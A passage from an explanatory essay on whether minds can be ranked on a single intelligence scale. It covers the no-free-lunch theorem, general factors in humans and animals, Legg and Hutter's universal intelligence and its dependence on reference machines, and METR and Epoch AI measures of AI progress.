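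Even "virtually all" does not fully answer the objection, because whether it applies depends on how we count tasks. Suppose a system leads on 97 tasks out of 100. If someone divides the three exceptions into 97 kinds of navigation, conversation and manual work, the system leads on only half of the tasks. We can prevent this by agreeing on a list of domains in advance, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rightly reply that we would then be relying partly on the list, and not only on the concept of intelligence, to rank systems.

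### Is any intelligence general?

Some researchers doubt that one system could ever lead in virtually all domains, because they think all intelligence is specialised. Two prominent figures in AI disputed this publicly in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly by the standards of machines because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

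Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He said the brain's architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that it was remarkable that humans had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

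LeCun and three colleagues answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They find it far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines, and argue that this would not help Hassabis even if it were true, because people with finite memory, time and attention can deal with only a tiny share of possible problems. People feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

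Hassabis and LeCun could both be right, because they are largely answering different questions. Hassabis describes what a mind could learn without practical limits, while LeCun describes how well it performs within them. Hassabis's answer still doesn't provide a single scale. If human brains and AI models are all approximate Turing machines, as he says, then in principle they could learn roughly the same things. We would have to rank them by speed, memory and how much data they need, and one system could be faster while another needed less data.

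The paper proposes replacing the goal of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system qualifies if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. The measure is how quickly it learns. Although the paper rejects generality, its definition is very broad. It requires that a system be able to exceed humans at every human task after a period of learning, whereas Bostrom's definition requires exceeding them only in virtually all domains.

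Measuring the speed of learning also doesn't remove the need for weights. If one system learns languages faster and another learns laboratory techniques faster, we have to decide which counts for more. The paper limits the tasks outside the human domain to those with utility, but it doesn't define utility. It mentions economic value and societal agreement as possible criteria, which could rank the same two systems differently.

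### The no-free-lunch theorem

The paper's mathematical argument against generality relies on the no-free-lunch theorem. In the version that Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved, a search method tries options one at a time and uses the results so far to choose the next. The theorem compares any two methods, a₁ and a₂, after each has tried m different options:

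Σ P(results | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(results | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a problem, which assigns a value to every option, and each sum runs over all possible problems. The equation means that, averaged over all possible problems, the two methods are equally likely to produce any given series of results, so no method is better than another on average. For example, if the aim is to find the highest point in a landscape, always walking downhill does as well on average as walking uphill or picking points at random.

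For example, suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. Carla opens box 1 and then box 2. David opens box 1 and, if it is empty, opens box 3. Carla finds nothing when boxes 1 and 2 are both empty, and David finds nothing when boxes 1 and 3 are both empty. Each of these happens in two of the eight arrangements, so Carla and David each find a prize in six.

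Now suppose that in the world they live in, boxes 1 and 3 are never both empty. Six arrangements remain, and David finds a prize in all six while Carla finds one in five. In the two arrangements that never occur, Carla would find a prize in one and David in neither, which exactly offsets his advantage in the actual world.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) observes that people often use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists and that researchers should concentrate on specific domains. LeCun and his colleagues use it this way, and add that a system with finite energy that tried to learn infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each. This added argument counts against a system that excels at literally everything, but not against one that beats humans at everything humans do, since that is a finite target and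 humans also have finite energy.

Whether the theorem holds depends on the set of problems. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of equally likely problems, all methods do equally well on average if and only if rearranging the values among the options always yields another problem in the set. David's world doesn't meet this condition, because it contains the arrangement in which only box 1 has a prize but not the one in which only box 2 does. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet it either.

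Wolpert and Macready accept that no practitioner faces a uniform draw of all possible problems. But they argue that knowing problems have some structure gives no reason to prefer one method to another unless we also know what the structure is. If we average over all the structures a world could have, the methods again perform equally well. This is a strong argument about what we can prove in advance, but a method that happens to fit our world can still do well in it, whether or not anyone can explain the fit.

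Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, try to identify the structure using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list can print them. Since there are few short programs, at most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. Problems drawn uniformly at random are therefore almost all noise, from which no method can learn anything. Real data, by contrast, usually compress well.

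To test whether different fields share this structure, Goldblum and colleagues trained image-recognition neural networks on tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as images. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks still compressed the correct answers, enough to guarantee mathematically most of their accuracy on new cases. The language model GPT-3 also assigned much higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and even language models with random, untrained settings favoured simple sequences. A learner with this bias towards simplicity can do well in many fields because simple patterns are common in all of them.

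There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, people tend to collect data in which they hope to find a pattern, so these datasets may be simpler than the world as a whole. Second, the results mainly concern one type of learner used for many problems, not one trained system that does everything. LeCun and his colleagues could accept these results and still maintain that a system trained only to fold proteins will do so better than one that also folds laundry. They cite evidence that training on several tasks at once can reduce performance when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

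Still, the reply removes the theorem's apparent support for the claim that no mind can be more capable than another in general. Minds that perform equally well on average over all possible problems may perform differently on the problems they actually meet. We could weight problems by how often they arise, but those weights depend on where one lives, and a squirrel faces different problems from a stockbroker. Legg and Hutter's universal measure is meant to avoid this dependence by weighting all computable environments by their simplicity.

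### Do abilities rise and fall together?

Almost every comparison of minds would depend on how abilities are weighted if those abilities were unrelated, but the weights would never matter if the abilities were perfectly correlated. Psychologists have studied where humans lie between these extremes since Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one cognitive test usually do well on others. The general factor, or *g*, is a single variable calculated to account for as much as possible of what the scores have in common. According to *A Modular Mind?*, it accounts for about 40% of the variation in human performance across cognitive domains.

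It is easy to read too much into that figure. Suppose that a set of n tests all correlate with one another equally, at r. The largest common component (a close relative of the general factor) then accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With ten tests, a share of 40% means a correlation of one third between any two of them. That is well above zero, but people can still be excellent at one thing and poor at another. If the tests were completely unrelated, the share would still be 10%, because each test accounts for its own tenth. With only five tests, this minimum is 20%, and a share of 40% requires a correlation of only a quarter. The same percentage therefore reflects weaker correlations when it comes from fewer tests.

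*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* raises the more basic objection that *g* describes how people in a population differ, and doesn't measure how general any one individual is or show what a mind must be like to be general. If a million identical people were all superb at everything, their scores would not vary, so there would be no *g*, even though each of them would have very general abilities.

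Researchers have found similar factors in other animals by giving sets of tests to many individuals of one species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports from non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds. The evidence from mice is especially extensive. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes how Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice five tasks that drew on different kinds of learning. Performance was positively correlated across all the tasks, and the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variation. By the formula above, this corresponds to correlations of about 0.23 to 0.29. Mice that did well on these tasks also tended to have better working memory, as is also true of humans.

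The pigeon paper, which draws on a review by Judith Burkart and colleagues among other sources, concludes that searches for a general factor in animals have usually found one. Song sparrows are an exception, because it took two factors to explain their results and some tasks did not fit the first. The paper suggests this may be because individual birds performed inconsistently from year to year. More broadly, an animal's results can vary between versions of the same task, which can affect whether a single factor appears.

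Similar statistics in different species can also have different causes. *Intra-individual variation* mentions a proposal that animals rely more on learning by association in these tests, while humans are more likely to look for rules. If so, "*g*" in mice and "*g*" in humans may be different things. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but describes it as only a statistical construct until other evidence validates it. As a first check, the researchers looked at whether the factor was related to how readily dogs explore and approach new things. Even if the two were related, the result would be hard to interpret, because exploring might improve a dog's abilities by giving it more chances to learn.

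These studies compare individuals within a species, so they don't show that species can be ranked. A factor that explains differences among mice may not explain how mice differ from monkeys. To compare species, Simon Reader and Kevin Laland collected published reports of primates inventing new behaviours, using tools and learning from one another. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that the three measures were positively correlated across the primate family tree. Chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys accounted for 96% of the recorded cases of tool use, and they remained far above average after a correction for how much researchers had studied each group. This is some evidence that these abilities evolve together. But the measures overlap, since an animal that uses a tool in a new way may be counted as both an inventor and a tool user, and field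 reports contain what observers found worth writing down.

An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues suggests a less uniform pattern. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that children aged two and a half performed much like chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world but clearly better on tasks about the social world. If humans simply had more of one general ability than chimpanzees, we would expect the children to do better on both. However, a general advantage could appear as children grow older.

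### The uneven profile of AI systems

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by analysing models' benchmark scores the way they analyse people's test scores. They should expect to find one even if models have no single underlying ability. Developers train many models in similar ways on similar data, and a larger budget tends to improve most scores. A common factor might therefore reflect differences in spending.

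The result would also depend heavily on which systems were included. Suppose four language models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a chess test, and each gets the same score on a translation test. The correlation between the tests is perfect. If we add a chess program that scores 100 on chess and 0 on translation, and a translation program with the reverse scores, the correlation falls to about −0.58, although the four language models haven't changed. No natural population of AI systems exists to settle whether the two specialised programs belong in the sample. *General intelligence disentangled* makes the related point that a common method of estimating ability from test results gives estimates relative to the population tested, so they are not properly comparable with those for another population that took the same tests.

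If intelligence has no single scale, there is good reason to be careful with human tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this shows human-level general intelligence. In people, an IQ score may be informative because it correlates with a wider range of other abilities. A model can have the score without those abilities, just as a sea otter can use tools without being able to count.

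In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI systems struggled with some things ordinary people find effortless, such as manual dexterity and reliably interpreting everyday visual scenes. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the development of Google's Gemini models, thinks current models are strong at programming and mathematics and are becoming more general in their reasoning, but still cannot learn from experience. He also said that he would probably have called them AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier. These are judgements rather than measurements, and lists of what AI cannot do tend to go out of date quickly. Still, these judgements suggest that the models have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from a typical person.

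Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that superintelligence may catch people off guard if they wait for machines to become just like us first. An uneven system could go from being partly superior to being superior in almost everything without ever resembling a human. Its average score might barely rise during this change. If the imaginary system with 97 strong tasks improved its three weak scores from 90 to 145, its average would rise by less than 1%, from 196.7 to 198.35. But it would now beat the best human on every task, so no choice of weights could put the human ahead.

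## The view that intelligence can be measured without reference to humans

If the ranking of two minds depends on which tasks we choose, one remedy is to include every possible task. The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed dozens of psychologists' definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula with no reference to humans or human tasks.

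### The formula

In this framework, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The reward works like the treats in dog training, which let a dog learn a trick that nobody could explain to it in words. Almost any game or test fits this pattern. In chess, the observation is the board, the action is a move and the reward comes with a win.

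The formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments, those that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

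Simple environments get more weight for two reasons. First, there are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Second, intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Preferring simple patterns helps on average only if simple patterns are common or count for more. The unequal weights also keep the no-free-lunch theorem from applying, since that theorem assumes all problems are equally likely.

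Averaging over environments also separates intelligence from luck. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger gives the player a $10 note for each "yes", but shoots the player for saying it in the thirteenth round. A clever player learns to say "yes" and dies, while a dull one may survive because they never noticed the pattern. The clever player still scores higher overall, because few simple environments penalize learning from experience.

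The formula places no limits on how an agent works inside, so humans, dogs and machines would all have a score on the same scale. An agent that acts at random would score near the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would also score very low, because it is excellent in one fairly complex environment and useless in the others. Even a simple program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, and presumably so would a dog. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well humans would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the senses, so some learning algorithms might not be far behind. AIXI, a theoretical agent, would score highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

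The formula provides a scale for intelligence but doesn't specify which scores count as superintelligent. Someone still has to choose that threshold, and setting it "far above the human score" would make the definition depend on humans again.

### Three environments and two reference machines

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. If a language has a built-in command for a game, a program for that game can be very short, but in another language the programmer has to spell out all the rules. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language.

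In a toy example, agents X and Y face a maze, a bargaining game, and a game that rewards them for alternating between two buttons. The programs here are unrealistically short to keep the numbers simple.

| Environment | X's expected reward | Y's expected reward | Program length and weight on machine 1 | Program length and weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 bit, 1/2 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
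| Maze | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Bargaining game | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 1 bit, 1/2 |

On machine 1, X scores 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.575 and Y scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1125 = 0.5125, so X is more intelligent. On machine 2, where bargaining is simple and pressing buttons is complicated, X scores 0.3125 and Y scores 0.7, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

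Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Switching reference machines changes the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program of fixed length can translate from one machine to the other. Twenty extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a large file, but in the intelligence formula each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

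### How much the reference machine can change

Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed that the problem was worse by proving, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that a suitable reference machine can put almost any agent at the top or bottom of the scale.

One of their proofs uses an environment in which one particular first action leads to no reward ever, and any other leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI uses its own reference machine to judge which environments are simple. Suppose that, with an ordinary one, it would begin by pressing the left button. We can construct another reference machine that gives 99% of the weight to an environment in which pressing left first leads to no reward. On the new scale, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The most intelligent agent on the first scale is therefore among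 the least intelligent on the second. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine also gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like.

AIXI can also behave stupidly if its own reference machine is badly chosen. Leike and Hutter construct one that makes AIXI expect no further reward if it departs from a fixed routine. AIXI therefore sticks to the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If the routine is to predict only every third digit of a string of zeros and ones correctly, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory". The measure was meant to make intelligence independent of people's choice of tasks, but it depends on a choice of programming language instead.

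Dominance is the only kind of ranking that needs no weights on tasks, but it also fails when every possible task is included. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, because wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one of them forever for its action and gives the other nothing. For example, a machine that outperformed humans at everything we know how to do would still score lower than a sleeping animal in an environment that rewards only sleep.

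Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their reference machines are unnatural, but defining a "natural" one to use instead has proved difficult. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to favour machines that other machines can easily simulate, which failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard machine.

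These results limit what can be proved with the measure, but don't make it useless. In practice, nobody would choose a programming language with a built-in reward for sleeping. Legg and Hutter found that the ranking of their simple example agents did not depend much on which natural reference machine was used. Rankings based on most simple machines would probably match when the differences between agents are large, such as that between Deep Blue and a dog, but vary when they are smaller.

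### A measure that nobody can compute

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every output. To find the shortest program that produces an output, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of these run for very long, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. So nobody can calculate the exact score of a human, a dog or a chatbot.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, though no one can check a sequence for every possible regularity. Researchers can still estimate universal intelligence by generating many environments at random and testing agents in them. Legg and Veness describe one such estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Any such test has to use an actual programming language, so its designers must choose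 a reference machine.

Another problem is that the simplest environments almost entirely determine the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's performance in them hardly affects its score. An environment of 100 bits has a weight below one in 10³⁰. The environments in which people run companies or prove theorems in physics are presumably far more complex than that. A machine could therefore become much better at both while its universal intelligence barely rose.

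### Growth towards a ceiling

Universal intelligence has an upper bound, since no agent can score higher than AIXI. Hutter (2012) asks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* whether this bound rules out an intelligence explosion.

He begins with games. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a player can learn a perfect strategy, and extra computing power cannot improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take far more computation than anyone can carry out, so chess programs can keep improving without ever reaching the limit.

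Suppose that perfect chess has an intelligence of 1, and that successive programs have an intelligence I of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Progress seems to be fading. But we could equally well record 1/(1 − I), which puts the programs in the same order:

| Program | I | Gain | 1/(1 − I) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | | 10 | |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.09 | 100 | 90 |
| Third | 0.999 | 0.009 | 1,000 | 900 |

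For the same three programs, the second gain is a tenth of the first on the original scale, which looks like a slowdown, but ten times the first on the new scale, which looks like an explosion. Numbers on the new scale grow without limit as programs approach perfect play.

Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. A program that gains 0.001 seems to him only slightly more intelligent, and a perfect player seems a thousand times as intelligent as a program at 0.001, not infinitely more. He is relying on intuition here, but the other scale can also be intuitive. If I is the share of games that a program plays without a mistake, and mistakes occur independently, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of games up to and including the first one with a mistake. Anyone who relied on a machine to run a power station would care more about this number. Hutter also recognises that a tiny lead near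 the maximum could decide which agent survives, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

Whether intelligence explodes therefore depends only partly on the scale used to measure it, because renumbering the scores cannot change which program wins or what a machine can do to the world.

The ceiling on intelligence would matter more to us if humans were close to it. In that case, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubts that humans are near-optimal at achieving their goals but says he can't rule it out. His main reason, which he presents as an extrapolation, is that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good argument that this series should stop with humans.

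### When faster is not more intelligent

Hutter also argues that getting faster does not necessarily mean getting more intelligent. If the computers running a simulated society became ten times faster, the inhabitants and their surroundings would speed up together. The inhabitants would notice only if they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. Outsiders would see them live ten times faster, but they would make exactly the same decisions as before.

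If the inhabitants alone sped up, they would have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. This may have a limit, since thinking longer about the same limited information eventually stops helping. If their surroundings alone sped up, the inhabitants would receive more information before each decision but have less time to think about it.

Legg and Hutter's formula ignores speed, because the environment waits for the agent to act. Two programs that always choose the same actions have the same universal intelligence, even if one takes a second and the other a century. In practice, though, a chess program with one minute per move can look further ahead on a faster computer and will usually find better moves. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

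### The same progress on two scales

Researchers test real AI systems on a limited set of tasks instead of in all computable environments, but they also have to choose a scale. Two of the best-known measures come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it for a set of 228 software tasks. METR asked software engineers to attempt the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. METR used experts' figures for the 29% of tasks without usable timings. AI systems then attempted the same tasks,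 usually several times each, and METR fitted a curve to each system's results:

log(odds of success) = α − β × log₂(task length)

A higher α means a more capable system, and β describes how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) define the time horizon as the task length at which the success curve reaches 50%.

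For example, a system with a one-hour time horizon has 1 to 1 odds of completing a one-hour task. If its odds halve whenever tasks become twice as long, they are 2 to 1 on half-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on fifteen-minute tasks. It then completes 80% of fifteen-minute tasks but only half of one-hour tasks, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that it can be trusted with an hour's work. This is roughly the pattern in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), where the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

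According to Nguyen and Fithian, the Epoch Capabilities Index relies on item-response theory, a method from educational testing that uses examinees' right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the examinees together. The index does not use human working time. This method allows Epoch to combine many tests into one figure, but the result is harder to interpret, because a score of 150 has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other systems.

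The two measures can give very different impressions of the same progress. METR's time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who relays a report by The Information on METR's latest figures. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI, in its post *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the growth of the best score on its index since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. If a system started with a time horizon of one hour and an index score of 150, and its successors kept to these trends, the figures would be:

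| Year | Time horizon | Logarithm (base 10) of the horizon in hours | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 150 |
| 1 | 10 hours | 1 | 165 |
| 2 | 100 hours | 2 | 180 |
| 3 | 1,000 hours | 3 | 195 |

The time horizon seems to grow explosively while the index rises steadily, but the logarithm of the time horizon also rises steadily. Someone who describes AI progress as exponential and someone who describes it as linear may therefore agree about every test result.

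### What the two scales can support

The time horizon is a ratio scale for the length of tasks, but this doesn't make it a ratio scale for ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

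They also estimated the systems' abilities directly, on an interval scale like degrees Celsius, so we can't call one system twice as capable as another. Epoch's index is a similar kind of scale, and even comparing differences on it is justified only if the statistical model describes the results well.

Lewis (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is even an interval scale. In his example, a machine that only occasionally made scientific breakthroughs would already transform the world, and improving its success rate would matter much less than getting above zero. On another task, the last few percentage points might matter most. He concludes that we can't tell from such scores whether AI is accelerating.

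This objection applies to a prominent recent finding from METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR described this as roughly two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times, for tasks that are easy to measure.

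Public models had not shown this change by September 2026, when Epoch AI's analysis of its index still showed a gain of about 14 points a year. METR's data included unreleased models, so the two results are compatible. But "twice as fast" is accurate only if a recent point represents as much progress as an earlier one. Part of the acceleration could come from the scale if later points are easier to gain, as some time-horizon gains were, and the true acceleration could be even larger if they are harder.

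Neither measure fully avoids reference to humans. METR's unit is the working time of human professionals, which is a poor guide to difficulty for AI on some tasks. *Is there a half-life* mentions simple spatial reasoning, which people do quickly but is hard for AI systems, and other tasks that AI does quickly but would take people extremely long. Epoch's index has no human unit, but people chose its tests.

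METR's scale also has a peculiarity similar to that of Hutter's second scale. A system that completed at least half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite time horizon, although it would still fail at many tasks and its ability would not be infinite in any other sense.

### Measuring the strongest systems

METR's scale becomes unreliable when AI systems can do most of its longest tasks, because nobody can tell at what task length their success rate falls to 50%. The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its tasks at the time.

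The uncertainty was already large below that limit. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper end is 13 times the lower end, a difference of more than a year of progress if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR nevertheless added longer tasks in an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a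 working week. But these results rely on METR's estimates of how long people would need for the added tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason in principle why the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI should stay the same for longer tasks.

The kind of task matters as well as its length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models on the results.

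Critics doubt that the time horizon describes ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Both criticisms concern what time horizons represent, and METR's tasks could still rank systems correctly even if a 40-hour time horizon did not mean that a machine could replace someone for a week.

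### Intelligence as efficient learning

METR and Epoch measure what a system can do, whatever it took to learn it. The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that skill is not the same as intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the details, his measure for each task is:

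efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is difficult when the task differs greatly from anything the system has met before. The full measure averages over a range of tasks, giving more weight to the more important ones.

Suppose Maria, who already speaks Spanish, learns Portuguese in 300 hours, while Jun, who speaks only Korean, needs 900 hours to reach the same level. Much of Maria's advantage comes from knowing Spanish. We can compare their intelligence fairly only if we account for what each of them knew beforehand.

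Chollet's puzzle test, ARC, is an attempt to measure intelligence without reference to humans. Each puzzle shows a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another, and the solver must work out the rule. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Chollet accepts that this makes the test human-centred, but argues that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that the human range is the one we know how to use.

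His measure makes intelligence relative to prior knowledge as well as to tasks, and prior knowledge is hard to quantify. A language model begins with almost no knowledge and reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. A child learns to speak from far fewer words, but with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The child is much more efficient if we count only what happens after birth, but the result could be different if we also count what evolution built into the brain. Nobody knows how to express that inheritance in the same units as text.

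## The view that humans have already crossed the decisive threshold

On the fourth view, the series from worms to dogs to humans stops with humans in one important respect, though Hutter saw no good argument that it should. At some point our ancestors became able to form and understand explanations, and no later step could matter as much. Machines may come to think faster and remember more than we do, but nothing they understand would be beyond us in the way calculus is beyond a chimpanzee.

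The physicist David Deutsch defends this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, summarises its claims that humans can explain anything that has an explanation and that an AI would have the same ability. Deutsch calls a mind with this ability a universal explainer. On this view, a human and a truly general AI would not differ in kind.

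### The case for a single threshold

In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked Deutsch why he expects this. Deutsch began with hardware and claimed, like Hassabis, that only speed and memory limit which programs the brain can run. People could overcome both limits, because if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

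Deutsch then considered whether understanding some concepts might require special equipment in the brain. He described the astronomer Martin Rees's view that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Deutsch replied that any such equipment would be a kind of computer, exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job, so we could in principle add one to a human brain.

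The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion from what is known about minds. The writer Vernor Vinge had predicted that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson replied in a 1998 collection of *comments on Vinge's Singularity* that understanding another mind depends mainly on whether one can think abstractly at all, which goldfish seem unable to do, and on how much one knows about minds in general. He adds that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, from far more restricted ones. Humans belong to the general kind, so he sees little reason to think that nobody could explain a superhuman mind's concepts to us. He accepts that one person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that none of their members does.

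In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding quotes Ramez Naam's example of a "Matrioshka brain", a hypothetical computer built around a star. We can already calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime. We also know that the speed of light would delay messages between two such brains, and game theory suggests that programs inside them would compete for resources. Chimpanzees can't work out anything comparable about human politics.

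These predictions are very general, however. We can know how much electricity a data centre uses without knowing what it is computing, and we could know the limits of a Matrioshka brain without following any of its thoughts. Another contributor to the 1998 collection argues that we might predict much of what superhuman minds do and still be unable to imagine what it is like to be one. Naam's example shows that such minds would not be completely incomprehensible, but it does not show how much of their reasoning we could follow.

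### From zero to one

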